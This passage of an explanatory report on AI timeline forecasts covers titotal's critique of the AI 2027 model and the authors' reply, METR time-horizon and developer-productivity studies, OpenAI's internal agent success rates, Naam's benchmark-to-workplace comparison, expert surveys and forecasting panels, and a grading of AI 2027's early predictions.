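The theoretical argument that the horizon must eventually become infinite depends on how METR scores the tasks. METR counts the share of tasks an AI completes, not whether it does better than people, and people also fail more often as tasks get longer. An AI could therefore beat people at every length and still have a finite horizon. The AI 2027 write-up acknowledged this, and added that very large horizons would still lend the curve some support.

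### Inputs, fit and code

Every simulation used exactly 15 minutes as the starting horizon and exactly 10% as the reduction, as if both were known. The reduction matters much more than the starting horizon. With a 5% reduction the curve reaches infinity after 90 months, and with a 15% reduction it does so after 30 months.

The model also fitted the past badly. It assumed that AI tools were speeding up research by about 10% in 2025 and that this boost would grow. Titotal ran the same equation backwards and found that it implied AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the contribution from AI tools was 3–30%.

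METR had only 11 data points at the time, too few to choose between curves. titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three parameters, and could hardly tell the fits apart. Yet the time horizon reached infinity by 2030 on one curve and was only a few months in 2030 on the other.

Other complaints were about differences between the write-up and the code. The team's preferred version of the model began by forecasting when AIs would match the best human score on RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of machine-learning engineering. The write-up described fitting an S-shaped curve to past scores, which gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. The code instead used dates that each forecaster had typed in, and Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. At first titotal called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the forecasters' estimates in a table, but still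 thought the write-up was misleading.

The AI 2027 website also showed a graph of the superexponential curve that did not come from the forecasting model. In its caption, each doubling took 15% less time than the last, instead of 10%. The graph left out the two earliest AI models in METR's data, which fitted the curve poorly, and showed Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an 80% horizon of 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and Alexander both shared versions of this graph, and Kokotajlo pointed out that a new model's result was consistent with it.

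### The reply

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 under their scheme for rewarding people who find mistakes. They apologised for the graph, which Lifland had found unrepresentative when he compared it with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. They dropped the argument about release dates and accepted that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model. They also agreed that they should have explained more clearly that forecasters had adjusted the RE-Bench dates by hand, and that even the "exponential" version grew faster than exponentially once AI began to speed up research. Lifland had already made the 10% reduction uncertain in an update that titotal saw just before publishing.

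They disagreed that a model should include only what the data can validate. AI-assisted research will probably matter a great deal, and leaving it out because nobody can measure it well amounts to assuming its effect is zero. They also defended adjusting a fit by judgement, and they had the stronger case on RE-Bench, because a curve fitted freely to the scores levelled off at about 0.5 although human solutions had already scored 1.0.

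Lifland conceded that the choice of function for the curve was fairly arbitrary but still expected growth to become superexponential, because going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. Lifland calculated that even someone who ruled out superexponential growth but accepted the rest of the model should give superhuman coders more than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. The updated model put that chance at about 25–40%, with median arrival dates of 2029 and 2030. The two first wrote that the criticism would not change their overall median much, but later edited the reply to say that it plausibly would.

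They also asked what people should use instead. titotal declined to offer an alternative and recommended plans that would work under very different timelines. That is good advice when such plans exist, but a government deciding whether to act this year or in five years still needs to estimate how likely different timelines are. A flawed model with visible assumptions is more useful for this than an unexplained guess, as long as nobody treats its output as a measurement.

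### What later models fixed

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 dropped the RE-Bench step and replaced the old treatment of AI-assisted research. The uplift and revenue anchors added in August 2026 make the forecast depend less on how the time-horizon curve bends. These changes deal with most of the specific errors.

The more general objection remains, because forecasters still choose the shape of the curve and many other inputs by judgement, and the newer model is more complicated than the one titotal thought too complicated. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions a simplified version by one of its researchers. That version makes it easier to see how much each assumption matters, but it doesn't supply the missing data.

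New measurements have ruled out the fastest curves. In August 2025, tdo (2025) pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that the line on the AI 2027 graph reached four hours by the end of that year. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, judged that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without very large jumps. titotal calculated that the original superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's median inputs and the boost from AI-assisted research, would have passed 1.5 work-months in mid-2026. METR's latest figure is about one working week, even at 50% success.

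METR's measurements have not ruled out the disputed curve, calculated without the research boost. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in February 2025, it gives about 16 hours for November 2026, while a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives about 6 hours. METR's latest result implies about 10 hours, if the 80% horizon is still a quarter of the 50% horizon. By December 2027 the curves would give about 2,600 hours and 47 hours, so another year of measurements should easily distinguish them. Until then, titotal's criticism is a reason to widen the forecast more than to move it later. Of the six curves in the review that arguably fitted METR's data in 2025, most reached a superhuman coder within ten years, one did so within about a year, and one never did.

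### Benchmark tasks and ordinary work

The AI Futures Project has called METR's time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*), but it could still be a poor guide to ordinary work. According to METR's note on its limitations (2026), the main differences are that real tasks often depend on knowledge of a particular codebase and have unclear goals, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. Scoring is also a problem because AI companies can train a model on any task that a computer can mark, so AIs get a lot of practice at the kind of task that is easiest to put in a benchmark.

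METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares automatic tests with manual review as ways of scoring an AI agent's work. The researchers gave 18 issues from two large open-source software projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' own maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. The agent passed the tests on 38% of the issues, but none of its work was ready to merge. The code often did what it was meant to do but lacked adequate tests or documentation, or fell short of the project's standards. An AI that does fairly well on automatic tests could therefore still leave a maintainer with a lot of work.

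Newsroom America reports that Kinniment and colleagues added judgement-based tasks in November 2026, and that AIs did worse than people on one that involved scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the article, welcomed the more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that the AIs fell short on them.

### METR's studies of developers

The 18 issues came from a larger METR experiment, which tested whether AI helps programmers in their normal work. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, in large projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI, which in early 2025 mostly meant a code editor called Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI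 had cut it by 20%.

METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original study took about 18% less time with AI (a 1.2x speed-up), and newly recruited developers took about 4% less (1.04x). Neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

METR thinks both figures are too low, partly because some developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined also said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the rest. The true speed-up is 10 hours divided by 7.5, or 1.33x. If the developer withholds the five tasks that AI helps with, the experiment will show no speed-up.

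METR's result is therefore good evidence about early 2025, when AI could pass benchmark tasks of about an hour without saving experts any time on familiar code, but poor evidence about late 2026. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a newer OpenAI survey of 101 people. The median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's staff in return for three months' access to the best agents. If output is proportional to headcount, the other 60% must produce at least as much with agents as the whole team would without them, which implies a speed-up of at least 1.67x. But this estimate again relies on people's opinions of their own productivity.

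### How OpenAI measures its own agents

OpenAI has begun to publish data on how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. It described the basic method in September in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier goes through records of researchers' work with coding agents, estimates how long each task would have taken a person, and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI excludes tasks whose outcome is uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months needed at least one human intervention.

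A follow-up published on 18 November under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), used an updated method and gave the share of tasks that agents completed with no intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
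| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The averages combine kinds of work with very different success rates. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, so a single time horizon can't represent both. An Automated Coder (AC) would have to manage the hard kinds too, so the 25% figure is more relevant to that milestone.

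### Naam's comparison

Three days after OpenAI's November report, the writer Ramez Naam used it to argue that the best-known forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares company data with time horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark. Because METR has not measured every model, Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into time horizons. At 80% success, these were 33 times as long as the horizon Naam derived from OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the one derived from Google's data on its own internal use, which appear in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The original AI 2027 scenario's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

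Each of those ratios uses the same models on both sides. Naam also converted the score of the best model available on 1 September into a time horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times the horizon inside OpenAI and 177 times the one inside Google, so those horizons must have been only about 12 minutes and 9 minutes.

The published success rates allow a rough check on the OpenAI figure. If three hours is typical of the shorter band and six hours of the longer one, a curve of METR's type through those two points gives a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes for October. METR's November result implies 40 hours and roughly 10 hours, which are about 17 and 35 times as long. Two points are very few for such a curve, and 17 minutes is far below both, but Naam's result for OpenAI is clearly in the right range.

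### How much of the gap is real?

Naam answered three objections from critics in an addendum. One was that the ECI may be the wrong measure, since converting it into hours could introduce errors. This probably doesn't matter much, because the rough check above gives a similar gap without using the ECI. Another was that Anthropic may be well ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam blames Anthropic for not publishing comparable data. That complaint is fair, but we still don't know whether the gap is smaller at Anthropic, the company whose progress matters most to the shortest forecasts.

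The most damaging objection is that some real tasks are impossible. Researchers ask for things that cannot work, describe them badly or change their minds halfway through. If a fifth of requests fail for reasons like these and an agent succeeds at 95% of the rest, its overall success rate is 76%. Its 80% horizon is then effectively zero, and no future model could raise it. METR removes broken tasks from its benchmark, so its 80% horizon has no such limit. Impossible tasks affect the comparison at 50% success much less, so the 17-fold gap there is more informative than the 35-fold gap at 80%.

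Part of the gap may also come from how each organisation counts human time. METR times newcomers to each task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, a one-hour task at OpenAI might count as 5 to 18 hours on METR's scale, which could explain most or all of a 17-fold gap. If the classifier estimates an outsider's time instead, this explains none of the gap.

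Companies want AIs to do work in their own code, to their own standards, from imperfect instructions. OpenAI's figures suggest that its agents still fail at more than half of such tasks when a person would need two hours or more. Success at separate tasks may not be enough for an AC, which would also have to do the work that lies between them. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects people to keep that work, which is hard to specify but still essential, even once AI can do every task that somebody can write down.

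### What the gap means for a date

Suppose the gap stays at a constant factor G, so that horizons at work and on the benchmark double at the same rate. AI then reaches any given horizon at work later than on the benchmark by:

delay = D × log₂(G)

Naam's factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 18 months at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, or 28 months at a doubling time of 5.5 months. So even a gap this large would delay a forecast date by only about two years, and a constant gap is no evidence that progress is slowing.

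Many forecasts already allow for some of this delay. Lifland's original threshold of 10 work-years was so high partly because METR's tasks are cleaner than real ones. Similarly, a forecaster might think that an AC must handle 40-hour jobs reliably in a real company, multiply by 50 to allow for the difference between benchmark tasks and real work, and arrive at a required horizon of one work-year. Adding Naam's gap to that forecast would count the same problem twice. Adding it is fair when the threshold is as low as Jurkovic's 1.5 work-months, which left little room for the difference. Forecasts that use uplift don't need the correction, because uplift already describes the workplace.

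Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or AI 2027 would predict. The published success rates also suggest slow growth at 80%. By the same two-point method, the 50% horizon rose from about 54 minutes in March to 2.3 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. By contrast, METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own benchmark.

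The difference between those rates matters far more than the gap itself. The table shows how long an 80% horizon at work, starting at 17 minutes in October 2026, would take to reach 40 hours, or about 7.1 doublings.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, as on METR's benchmark | 26 months | December 2028 |
| 5 months, as for OpenAI's 50% horizon | 36 months | October 2029 |
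| 19 months, as for OpenAI's 80% horizon | 11 years | early 2038 |

The last row is the least reliable. It depends on seven months of data and on extending a curve well outside the range of the two points, and impossible tasks would hold down the 80% horizon in the same way. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate progress if researchers give agents harder work as the agents improve, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid. The five-month rate is better supported and not much slower than the benchmark's. But growth at high reliability is what matters for an AC, and the workplace data are weakest there.

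## What do surveys, forecasting panels and company leaders expect?

Most published dates for advanced AI come from asking people, not from models of time horizons or uplift. The answers range from 2027 to the next century. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it arises because people are answering different questions.

### Published AI researchers

The largest surveys of AI researchers are the four rounds of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2023 round went to people who had published in six leading venues and included two questions about AI that outperforms people at everything.

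One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The other was about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 survey and this one. Sarma and colleagues note that over that period the 50% date moved earlier by 13 years for the first question and 48 years for the second.

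More than 1,000 researchers answered the next round, in December 2024. Their median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these problems in September 2026, and by October, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. The median date was nearly 30 years too late, which is a reason to be wary of the same respondents' other distant dates, although mathematics may have suited AI unusually well. The question's wording probably mattered here too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked a different group whether AI would solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and the median expert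 gave that looser outcome a 60% chance.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now puts questions every month to its expert panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists. It also puts the questions to superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their answers from April and May 2026.

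Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. They then gave dates for this, assuming it would happen. The median expert put the chance at 80% and the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80%, with a median date of 2047.

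Without the assumption, those dates would be later. Multiplying the experts' figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts their overall median at about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

The same experts expected very large effects sooner than AGI. On a ten-level scale of technological impact devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, they gave AI on average a 24% chance of having an impact comparable to that of agriculture by 2040, and an 11% chance of one comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance of change large enough to meet Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, compared with about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The two forecasts are consistent if AI can transform the world without outperforming top professionals at every office job, which seems plausible.

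The Forecasting Research Institute initially misreported a result from an earlier round of the panel. Panellists read three scenarios for 2030 and estimated what share of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match. The institute presented the figure for the "rapid" scenario, 23%, as a probability, but a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute revised its text after critics objected, according to the comments under its *Introducing LEAP*, and titotal wrote a full explanation of the error. The AGI question avoids this problem because panellists gave the probability that a majority would agree.

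### Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus users can change their forecasts at any time. In early December 2026, the estimate for the site's question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, based on predictions from about 1,900 forecasters.

To count, a single system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, do well on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. None of these tests measures professional work, so a system could pass all four and still be a poor lawyer. A system could also replace most office workers but not count because it couldn't assemble the car.

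The Metaculus median for the question in Barnett (2020) has moved a lot, though the criteria have stayed the same. In February 2025 the median was April 2030, with a 25% chance before October 2026 and a 25% chance after April 2038. By October 2025 it had slipped to October 2033. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* still gave a median of 2033 in February 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. By July the median was earlier again, at November 2030. The number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,800 during the 2025 slip, so new forecasters may account for some of that change.

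Metaculus also has a question with a lower bar, about when a "weakly general" AI system will arrive. In July 2026 the median forecast was September 2027, with the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* is a play-money market on a copy of the harder Metaculus question. In April 2026 its expected date was 2036, several years later than the Metaculus date. The two crowds may hardly disagree, though, because Manifold's figure is a mean, which the possibility of very late dates pulls later, and the Metaculus figure is a median.

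### Company leaders and investors

Company leaders generally give the earliest dates. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's prediction that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". In late 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, expected AI to be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025.

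Two leaders of Google DeepMind have given more recent forecasts. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, expected AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning AI that can do the cognitive tasks a typical person can do. The two forecasts give similar dates, but Hassabis's standard is higher, since a typical person could not derive general relativity.

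Some forecasts don't define AGI. The investor Nathan Benaich's State of AI Report (2026) lists nine predictions for the next 12 months, and the last one reads, in full, "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Korean for "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), points out that nobody will be able to prove this prediction right or wrong, whereas the other eight describe events that can be checked. Lee also suggests that leaving out a definition may be more honest, because the choice of definition largely decides the date, but the forecast still isn't useful without one.

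Predicting early dates helps company leaders raise money and recruit staff. But leaders also see unreleased models months before outsiders do, so their forecasts may be informative. Todd's review of the past 18 months found that leaders' forecasts were only slightly too optimistic, while most other groups underestimated progress.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and it asks the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing frontier development. Salesmanship is also a poor explanation for this statement, because people who are merely trying to sell a product rarely ask for the means to slow it down. But people who choose to work at AI companies probably expected fast progress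 before they joined.

### How one survey produced both 2047 and 2116

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for full automation of occupations was 69 years later than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Yet full automation should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation.

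For both questions, the researchers were instructed to consider feasibility, not adoption. The long gap between their answers therefore shouldn't reflect the time needed for economic deployment, which Sarma and colleagues say full automation requires as well as capability. In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether respondents really expect AI that does everything better than people to go unused for several generations, and notes that the gap puzzled the survey team.

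No individual necessarily believed that, because different respondents answered the two questions. The questions also differed in more than the choice between "task" and "occupation". Only the task version included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before answering the occupation version, respondents forecast the automation of several particular jobs, which may have made them think about the hardest ones. It is much easier to think of a surgeon and doubt that a machine could do the job than to imagine "every task" in detail.

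Median dates exaggerate differences like this when the forecast probability rises slowly. The occupation forecast rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. At that rate, raising everyone's probability by 10 points would bring the median forward by about 20 years. The 48-year shift since 2022 therefore reflects a smaller change in opinion than it suggests.

The effect of the wording is still large when measured in probabilities. In 2047, when the task forecast reaches 50%, the occupation forecast is only at about 15–20%, so the wording made what is arguably the same event seem two to three times as likely. The dates at which the two forecasts reach 10% are ten years apart, which is also a large gap for anyone judging whether 2027 is plausible.

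Survey results also depend on smaller choices about how to frame the questions and analyse the answers. Some respondents give the year by which they expect a stated probability, and others give the probability by a stated year. Sarma and colleagues report that such changes of framing, with the definition held constant, can move the median by 10 to 15 years. Analysts then have to turn each person's three answers into a curve and combine the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reworked the 2023 data with different choices at these steps and found a 20% chance that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Surveys this sensitive are too imprecise to distinguish 2030 from 2035, though they can show that researchers as a group expect human-level AI this century.

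### Strengths and weaknesses of each method

Sarma and colleagues compare surveys, crowd forecasts, models based on computing power, and scenarios. They find that forecast dates have moved earlier across methods and definitions, and argue that this shift is more credible because independent methods agree on it.

These forecasting methods are not fully independent. The Metaculus page lists the November 2026 forecast by Lifland and colleagues among the key factors for its own forecast. Metaculus users, survey respondents and modellers see the same benchmark results, and many read one another's work. When their forecasts move together, they may all be reacting to the same piece of evidence.

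Surveys reach the largest number of people with technical knowledge, but building AI systems doesn't make someone good at forecasting. Surveys are also slow. AI Impacts was still preparing the results of the December 2024 survey in October 2025. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative capabilities come in the late 2020s, annual assessments will arrive too late to inform decisions.

Crowd forecasts can respond to news within hours. Metaculus has a good record on near-term political and economic events, but that record may not carry over to its AGI question. The question is scheduled to close in 2199, so a forecaster who is wrong about the 2040s won't find out for a long time. Its criteria also date from 2020, when passing a programming test was a better sign of general ability than it is now.

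Models based on computing power use fairly regular trends, such as the growth of hardware and investment, and readers can see which assumption produces the date. Their main weakness is that they lack independent testing. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to examine the influential models as rigorously as they examine climate models. titotal's review of AI 2027 was roughly this kind of examination, but it was the work of one volunteer after publication. Scenarios are useful for planning because a government can prepare for a plausible crisis without agreeing on its probability, but for the same reason they are poor evidence about when anything will happen.

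### What remains once definitions match

The table shows how much the milestones differ. Kokotajlo's forecast is for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

| Forecast | What AI must do | Physical work? | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 survey, tasks | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2047 |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than workers | Yes | 2116 |
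| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Beat 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | No | About 2057 |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | Pass four fixed tests | One task | April 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | Match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No | 2030 |
| Legg, November 2026 | Match a typical person at cognitive tasks | No | Before 2028 |

Different definitions explain much of the gap between Metaculus and the expert panel, since the four tests are far easier than outperforming nearly every professional. They also explain why Legg's date is so early. But they can't explain why the panel's date is about a decade later than the 2023 survey's 2047, because the survey's milestone includes physical work and should be harder to reach. Who answered and how the organisers asked the question must also matter.

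The groups' forecasts are much closer together on a precisely defined measure. The panel forecast when an AI would succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks on METR's benchmark. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. When the survey opened in April 2026, the measured 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. If it doubled every 4 to 4.5 months, the range the AI Futures Project had adopted earlier that month, it would reach eight hours in February or March 2027. The experts' median was therefore about three years later than the trend, rather than thirty. METR's November result suggests an 80% horizon of around 10 hours, which would mean that all of these dates were too late.

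The large disagreement is about how soon AGI will follow AI that can do eight-hour tasks. The median expert expected such AI in 2030 but AGI at least 20 years later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was 2030. The two definitions are close, though TED-AI has to match more capable people and the panel's AGI has to succeed in every occupation. Requiring success in every occupation might add several years, but it is hard to see how it could add 27. Most of the gap seems to reflect a real disagreement over whether AI that can do a day's work will soon be able to do nearly all professional work.

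More data may not quickly settle disagreements between forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. METR ran a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters, described in *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), partly because people disagree about what measurements of AI's research ability imply. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to differences between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

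Some of the gap may exist because the panel's answers are out of date. The panel answered in the spring, months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Metaculus users could respond to that estimate at once, but their median date moved earlier by only seven months between July and early December.

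## How accurate have near-term forecasts been?

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though Minsky later disputed the quotation. Both periods passed without a machine that came close to either description.

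The two famous mistakes show that experts can be confident and wrong by decades, but not how accurate experts usually were, because people remember the boldest forecasts and forget the rest. A 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers is a better test because it asked about 32 specific milestones. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right". By then AI could write high-school essays but could not yet fold laundry or master the game Angry Birds.

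Forecasters have since made many more predictions with numbers and dates attached, and enough of these have come due to score.

### AI 2027 against events

The AI 2027 scenario contains many figures that people could check later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the figures for 2025 with what happened and expresses the results as a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1x means that events are keeping up with the scenario. The overall grade in February 2026 was about 0.65x, meaning that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

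Dividing the scenario's timing by the multiplier gives a new date:

real time since publication = scenario time since publication / multiplier

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future.

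The average combines predictions that differed widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. Time horizons grew at 1.04x the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66x the pace of the erroneous curve on the AI 2027 website. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug fixes in open-source software. The scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Lifland and Kokotajlo also think that no company had trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they are very unsure because companies reveal so little about training.

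The worst grade, 17%, was for uplift in software research. In comments on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that uplift had risen about as steeply as expected, but from a lower starting point than the team had believed in April 2025. With invented numbers, suppose the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3x to 1.6x, and the team now thinks it rose from 1.05x to 1.35x. Both rises are 0.3, but measured from the old starting point, uplift has gained only 0.05, or 17% of the expected amount. Kokotajlo's explanation is a good reason not to conclude that progress was six times too slow, but AI was still contributing much less to research than the scenario assumed.

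The overall grade also depends on how the authors average the predictions. They grouped related predictions into categories and averaged the categories, which gave between 58% and 66%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. For example, if one category contains four benchmarks, all at 90%, and another contains only uplift, at 20%, the two categories average 55% but the five predictions average 76%. Grouping is the better choice because similar benchmarks provide largely overlapping evidence, but the range of results means the 65% is only a rough estimate.

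In August 2026 the team raised the grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise came from new data, especially on revenue. The scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the two grades aren't directly comparable, because in August the team dropped its late-2025 predictions about computing power and its mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified. The largest remaining numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had barely changed on the team's chosen survey measure. The scenario also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of that.

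The team calculated that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

### Should the scenario have run early?

A pace below 100% doesn't prove that the authors were biased. They wrote what seemed most likely at each point, and a scenario built that way tends to predict events too early. A commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's review of the scenario after six months, explained that this happens because a step can finish only slightly sooner than expected but much later.

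Suppose a story has three consecutive steps, each with a 50% chance of taking four months, a 25% chance of taking three and a 25% chance of taking a year. A story that allots the most likely time to each step, four months, lasts 12 months. But the three steps take about 17 months on average, so events would on average unfold at about 70% of the story's pace. Grades of 65% to 90% are therefore roughly what a sensible scenario of this kind should get. They would be disappointing for a median forecast, which should be too early only about half the time.

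### Outside checks

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions. They published a spreadsheet of predictions and outcomes, but they decided which sentences counted as predictions, how to group them and which to drop later.

The six-month review independently reached a similar result. The scenario's forecasts for AI agents in August 2025 were 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of basic computer tasks, and 85% on SWE-bench Verified. By the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62% on OSWorld and 82% on SWE-bench Verified, and a few days later an agent built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld. The reviewer concluded that the scenario was late "by weeks, not months".

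Commenters were less impressed. The OSWorld scores came from a revised version of the benchmark, and the 82% used extra computing power to run attempts in parallel. A month is also a long delay for a forecast made four or five months ahead. One commenter estimated that progress was 20–25% slower than predicted, and another that progress on SWE-bench Verified was 33% slower. Those estimates amount to 67–80% of the predicted pace, close to the authors' own range.

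An unaffiliated tracker has sorted 53 of the scenario's predictions. It lists 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as showing only early signs and 9 as not yet testable. Its maintainer found that most capability predictions were running late, but several about security were early. For example, Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software flaws about a year before the scenario's AI gained that ability. The tracker is only partly independent, because the maintainer uses the AI Futures Project's own grades as a reference point.

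A more serious limitation is that sceptics expected much the same from 2025. A commenter on the six-month review doubted that even a firm critic of AI 2027 would have made a much larger error over a few months. Another, who hesitantly accepted the sceptic label, expected technical progress to diverge from the scenario only from the start of 2027, when the scenario's AI becomes able to continue research without people. The authors' predictions have therefore done well so far on the part of the scenario that critics found most plausible.

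### The 2022 tournament

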